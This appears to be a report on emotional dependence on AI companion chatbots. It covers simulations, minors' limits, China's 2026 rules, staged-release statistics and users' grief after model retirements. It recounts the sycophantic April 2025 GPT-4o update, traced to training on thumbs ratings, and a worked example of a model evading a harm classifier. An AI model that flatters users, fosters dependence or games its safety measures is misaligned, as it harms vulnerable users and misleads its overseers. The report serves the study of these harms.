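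Picano and Niyato tested the method on 600 simulated users for 30 turns each. When redirecting users worked well, planning two replies ahead added little: 2.7% of users reached the last stage with the planner, compared with 3.3% with a simpler filter that remembered the conversation and 2.7% with a filter that read only the latest message. When redirecting worked less well, 2.7% reached it with the planner and 17.8% with the filter that had memory. These two methods scored almost equally on usefulness. Planning ahead therefore matters most if attachment is hard to reverse once it has formed.

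Nobody knows whether it is, and the simulation assumes much of what a developer would want to find out. Its rule that companionship replies make escalation 7.4 times as likely as neutral ones is based on a correlation in the delusional-spiral logs. Picano and Niyato chose the basic rate of escalation themselves because they found no published figure. They also gave redirection the lowest score for usefulness, so a reply that led a lonely user to phone a friend would score a quarter as high as one that deepened her attachment to the chatbot.

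The simulated messages came from a language model. The researchers tested how well the system detected cues in 177 real messages, but they judged its accuracy against answers from other language models. They say the method still needs validation on data collected from real users over time. Thirty turns in one episode are also very different from months of separate sessions, when a user may make a friend or lose a job between chats.

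A real version would need to keep running estimates of each user's loneliness and attachment. Some users would find this seriously intrusive, particularly if the company also sold advertising or subscriptions. A company could limit the harm by keeping the estimates away from its marketing staff, deleting old ones, and letting users see and correct their own.

### Limits for minors

Lawsuits over harm to teenagers have led companies to restrict young users more than adults. In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day and gradually lowered the limit.

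OpenAI has kept ChatGPT open to teenagers but limits sensitive content, suggests breaks and gives parents tools to manage their children's use. In the August 2026 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol complied with the stricter rules on emotional reliance in 92.1% of difficult cases, about the same as the models before it. An access ban does not depend on the model getting such replies right, but it takes away harmless uses and any comfort teenagers found in the chatbot.

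Both approaches depend on knowing a user's age. If 10% of a service's users are minors and its age check correctly classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults, half of the people it restricts will be adults. These adults would have to prove their age or accept the limits, while one minor in ten would still get the adult version. A service can catch more minors with a stricter check, but it will then restrict more adults or demand more documents.

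### China's rules on human-like AI services

China has gone further than most countries by addressing emotional dependence in law, in response to concern about attachment to AI, especially among young people. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, cited by Xinhua, over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI and did not want to talk to real people. This is troubling, although it does not show that those children are dependent on AI.

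Five government bodies published the rules in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. They apply to services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises the main duties.

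| Area | What providers must do |
|---|---|
| Dependence | Avoid excessive catering to users, emotional manipulation, and designs meant to replace social contact or cause addiction |
| Disclosure | Tell users that they are interacting with AI, and show a pop-up reminder if they seem excessively dependent |
| Time | Remind users how long they have been using the service after every two consecutive hours |
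| Crises | Respond calmly to extreme emotion, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger |
| Leaving | Stop promptly when the user asks, without prolonging the conversation |
| Minors | Offer no virtual partners or relatives, get a guardian's consent for other companion services for under-14s, and provide time limits and parental controls |
| Older users | Give guidance on healthy use and display clear warnings |
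| Assessment | Report on safety before launch, and again on reaching one million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

The two-hour reminder may apply only when a user shows signs of dependence. Latham & Watkins list it among the duties for that situation, but Xinhua presents it as a general rule.

The final rules also seem milder than the draft in one respect. Mayer Brown (2026) said the draft banned simulating an older user's relatives, but Latham & Watkins' summary of the final version mentions only guidance, warnings and help for older people. A widow could therefore still talk to an imitation of her husband, which might comfort her or make it harder for her to accept his death.

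The fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. That is a small amount for a large company, but regulators can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat.

The rules began to affect users before they came into force. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba decided to withdraw user-created agents from Doubao and Qwen. Some users, including adults whom the ban on virtual partners does not cover, lost companions they had designed.

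Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argues that policymakers should also look for ways to support people who seek social comfort from AI. This is a fair criticism of a policy that relies on limits, because a person who loses an AI companion is still lonely. But it does not show that the limits fail, since some people may turn back to friends.

The rules could also miss people who become attached to an ordinary assistant, because they exclude work assistants and educational services that do not involve continuing emotional interaction. The student first used her chatbot to plan coursework, and a regulator would have to decide whether the service still counted as educational once she was confiding in it every night.

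## Checking that a change works and does no new harm

A company that makes its chatbot less warm, or adds a break reminder, still has to find out whether its users are better off. It can run repeatable tests before release, then give the change to a small random group of users, then monitor logs, surveys and reports once everyone has it. It should decide in advance which results would make it stop, because a team that has spent months on an update will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

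| Stage | What the company checks | What should stop or reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Scores on the same test conversations as the old version, and hands-on testing by experts | More replies that encourage self-harm or endorse delusions, or an expert's concern that nobody has resolved |
| Limited randomised release | Replies, complaints, survey answers and departures, compared with users of the old version | A serious harm that reviewers trace to the change, or a result that cannot rule out an unacceptable increase in harm |
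| Full release | Logs, surveys and incident reports, compared with a small random group still on the old version | A lasting rise in harm compared with that group, or a new kind of case |

Two versions with similar total scores can differ in when they offer help, which matters because someone in a long delusional conversation needs help late as well as early. Kirgis and colleagues found that, on the ChatGPT website, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 referred simulated users to outside help about equally often. But ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more common as the conversation went on.

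### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went through several of these checks but still made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

Most of the evidence favoured release. The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, and the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it.

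The main warning came from some expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, although staff had discussed the risk. The company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process either. OpenAI gave more weight to its good metrics than to the testers' vague unease, and released the model.

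The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also used thumbs ratings to judge A/B tests, so a model trained to earn more of them was likely to do well in those tests whether or not it was good for users.

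OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This quick reversal was possible because the fault was obvious to users. A rise in emotional dependence would be much harder to notice in a weekend. In the relationship-seeking trial described earlier, sadness about parting rose mainly in the fourth week.

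Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even small updates with their known limitations, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Volunteers can report problems sooner, but they are probably keener than most users, so they can't replace a random group.

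In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol even though it scored poorly in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI had better evidence for this release because its experiments with real users measured bad replies instead of what users liked.

### How many people a limited release needs

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and looks for problems at each step. If it chooses the early users at random and compares them with others still on the old version, the release is also a randomised trial. The company should keep each person on the same version rather than assign a version to each conversation, because it can't measure the long-term effect of either version on someone who switches between them every day.

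The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users with the problem on the old and new versions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. To detect a fall to 0.10%, a company would need:

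7.84 × (0.001498 + 0.000999) / 0.00000025 = about 78,000 people per group

It would expect about 117 cases in one group and 78 in the other. Smaller improvements need far more people.

| Fall in the share of users affected | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.15% to 0.075% | About 31,000 |
| 0.15% to 0.10% | About 78,000 |
| 0.15% to 0.14% | About 2.3 million |

These figures assume perfect detection. If a classifier also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 unaffected users, detecting the fall to 0.10% would take about 141,000 people per group.

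ChatGPT has enough users for this, but a companion app with 50,000 users does not. A smaller company could instead use a measure that applies to every user, such as a loneliness score. It would then need only about 6,300 people per group to detect an average difference of 0.05 standard deviations. It would still have to review every serious case individually.

A small trial that finds no significant difference does not show that a change is safe. Suppose 15 of 10,000 people on the old version have a crisis, and 18 of 10,000 on the new one. The risk is 1.2 times as high on the new version, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.4, so the new version could have doubled the risk. A *non-inferiority test* avoids this mistake. The company sets the largest increase it would accept, perhaps 20%, and expands the release only if the whole interval lies below that limit.

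For harms that develop slowly, the company can keep a small random group of users on the old version for several months. This is reasonable when nobody knows which version is better, but it would be wrong if the company already has good reason to think the old version is dangerous.

### When nobody can randomise

Sometimes a law requires a company to change its product for everyone at once, and outside researchers can rarely control who gets an update. In either case, researchers can use an *interrupted time series*, which extends the trend from before a change and compares it with what happened next. Suppose monthly complaints rise steadily from 100 to 150 over six months. The company then changes its chatbot and receives 140 complaints the next month. That is more than the earlier average of 125, but 20 fewer than the 160 expected from the trend.

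*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a Reddit community for people with AI partners. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the language's positivity changed little at first, but a slight upward trend became a downward one. The researchers' choice of posts may explain part of this shift. Starting in October 2025, they collected the highest-scoring posts and the newest ones, so ordinary posts probably make up more of the later data.

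The method can also give outsiders an early warning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 Reddit posts. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support or becoming attached to it began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Its monitoring method would have detected this growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before the failed update.

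Dai and colleagues' analysis of past trends allowed a change in direction only at 12 major model releases, so it could mistake the effect of another event around the same time for the effect of a release. They note that causal claims would require a fuller analysis with strong assumptions. People also post about what seems worth posting, which may not match how they use the product. This evidence is enough to start an investigation but not to justify withdrawing a model.

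App reviews are another source. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) matches reviews of Character.AI to the app version available when each user wrote. This could reveal a bad update, but a company can change the model on its servers without releasing a new app version.

*Difference-in-differences* adds a comparison group that did not get the change:

effect = (changed group after − changed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

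Suppose a company starts encouraging users to contact friends, but only in one country. These are invented shares of users who show signs of dependence:

| | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the change | 0.20% | 0.14% | −0.06 points |
| Country without it | 0.18% | 0.16% | −0.02 points |

The estimated effect is −0.06 − (−0.02) = −0.04 percentage points, or four fewer cases per 10,000 users. Without the second country for comparison, the company would have attributed a drop of six cases per 10,000 to the change.

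The calculation assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the change. If university terms ended that month only in the first country, students going home to their families could explain the whole effect. The company should check whether the two countries followed the same trend in earlier months, including the same month a year earlier.

### When the numbers improve but the harm continues

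A measure becomes less trustworthy when a company trains a model on it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies a day that encourage dependence, and a classifier catches 800 of them. The company trains the model to avoid replies that the classifier flags. The flagged replies fall to 80, but the model also learns phrasing that the classifier misses, and the missed replies rise from 200 to 400. Flagged replies have fallen by 90%, but the total number of replies that encourage dependence has fallen by only 52%, from 1,000 to 480.

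The company therefore needs at least one measure that it did not use in training, such as ratings by clinicians who have not seen the training definitions, or users' answers about their sleep and friendships.

Harm can also disappear from the logs because the people affected have left. Suppose 1,500 of a company's million users are dependent on its chatbot. The company makes the chatbot colder, and 500 of those dependent users move to a rival. The rate of dependence falls from 0.15% to 0.10%, the same improvement as in the trial above, although nobody has become less dependent.

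Lee and colleagues interviewed people who had "ported" their AI companions to another service by taking instructions and records of past conversations with them. Of the 2,000 discussion threads the researchers sorted by topic, 156 were about experiences with different models or moving between platforms. To learn what happens to people who move, a company would need to get users' permission, before the change, to survey them afterwards. It would then compare everyone originally assigned to each version, including those who left, and ask which other chatbots they used.

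### Grief after an update

In February 2023 Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adults in other countries. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) recounts that users described their companions as "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized".

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared this change with the release of GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than the model it replaced. They analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*).

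| | Replika, February 2023 | ChatGPT, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental health figures are based on words such as "depressed" and "can't cope", not diagnoses, and De Freitas cautions that Reddit users are not typical.

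The figures are also shares of posts, not of people. If a forum had 1,000 posts in the first month and 130 were negative, about 400 extra complaints would raise the negative share to 38% even if every other post stayed the same. The results are good evidence that updates distress some users, but they cannot show how many users or for how long.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, but restored the older model within days after protests. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during that first week or so. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks.

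On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If this share includes people on the free version, who could not choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. Even 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship. A language model sorted the posts, and checks of its accuracy are still at an early stage.

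OpenAI had reasons to replace ChatGPT-4o. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests on the ChatGPT website, it showed three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5, after weighting for severity. Some people with AI companions also welcomed the change. One told Lee and colleagues that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". None of these studies measured both the benefit and the grief in the same people, so they cannot show which was larger.

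Ordinary tests may not predict which changes will upset people. Users had called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports no change in measured empathy across three generations of GPT models tested on 14 scenarios.

### Notice, gradual change and user involvement

Warning people before a chatbot is changed or retired could give them time to save their conversations, say goodbye and arrange other support, but the evidence that it reduces distress is weak. Negative posts rose less after the release of GPT-5, which OpenAI had advertised in advance, than after Replika's abrupt change. However, Replika is explicitly for intimate relationships, which could also explain the difference, and users had little warning in August 2025 that GPT-4o would disappear. They posted more in 2026, when they had two weeks' notice, but by then the campaign to keep GPT-4o was well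 organised and its retirement looked permanent, which could explain the increase.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose running old and new models side by side for a while, letting users export their records, and assessing the likely effect on users before each change. They have not tested these designs, and their findings suggest a possible drawback. In the roughly 800 Reddit posts they analysed, people who thought they could get a companion back often kept trying to repair it, and one described an addiction to a cycle of pain. A long overlap between models might prolong this, and exported records can help someone rebuild the same companion elsewhere.

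Involving users might reduce their anger at losing a choice. Lai found that this loss helped turn private grievances into a collective protest, and cites earlier research in which people adapted better to changes they could opt into. OpenAI says feedback from GPT-4o users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it has added controls for warmth. But users who turn the warmth up may undo a change meant to reduce dependence. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives GPT-5.1's retirement date as 11 March, less than four weeks after GPT-4o's, so anyone who had settled on GPT-5.1 soon had to move again.

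None of these studies randomly assigned people to different kinds of ending. A company could do so the next time it retires a model by giving some users two weeks' notice, giving others eight weeks, and letting a third group choose their own date within those eight weeks. Researchers would survey all three groups about mood, sleep, time with friends and use of other companions one week and three months after the loss. The third group matters because people in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily. They may already have been ready to leave, so random assignment would show whether having the choice helps.
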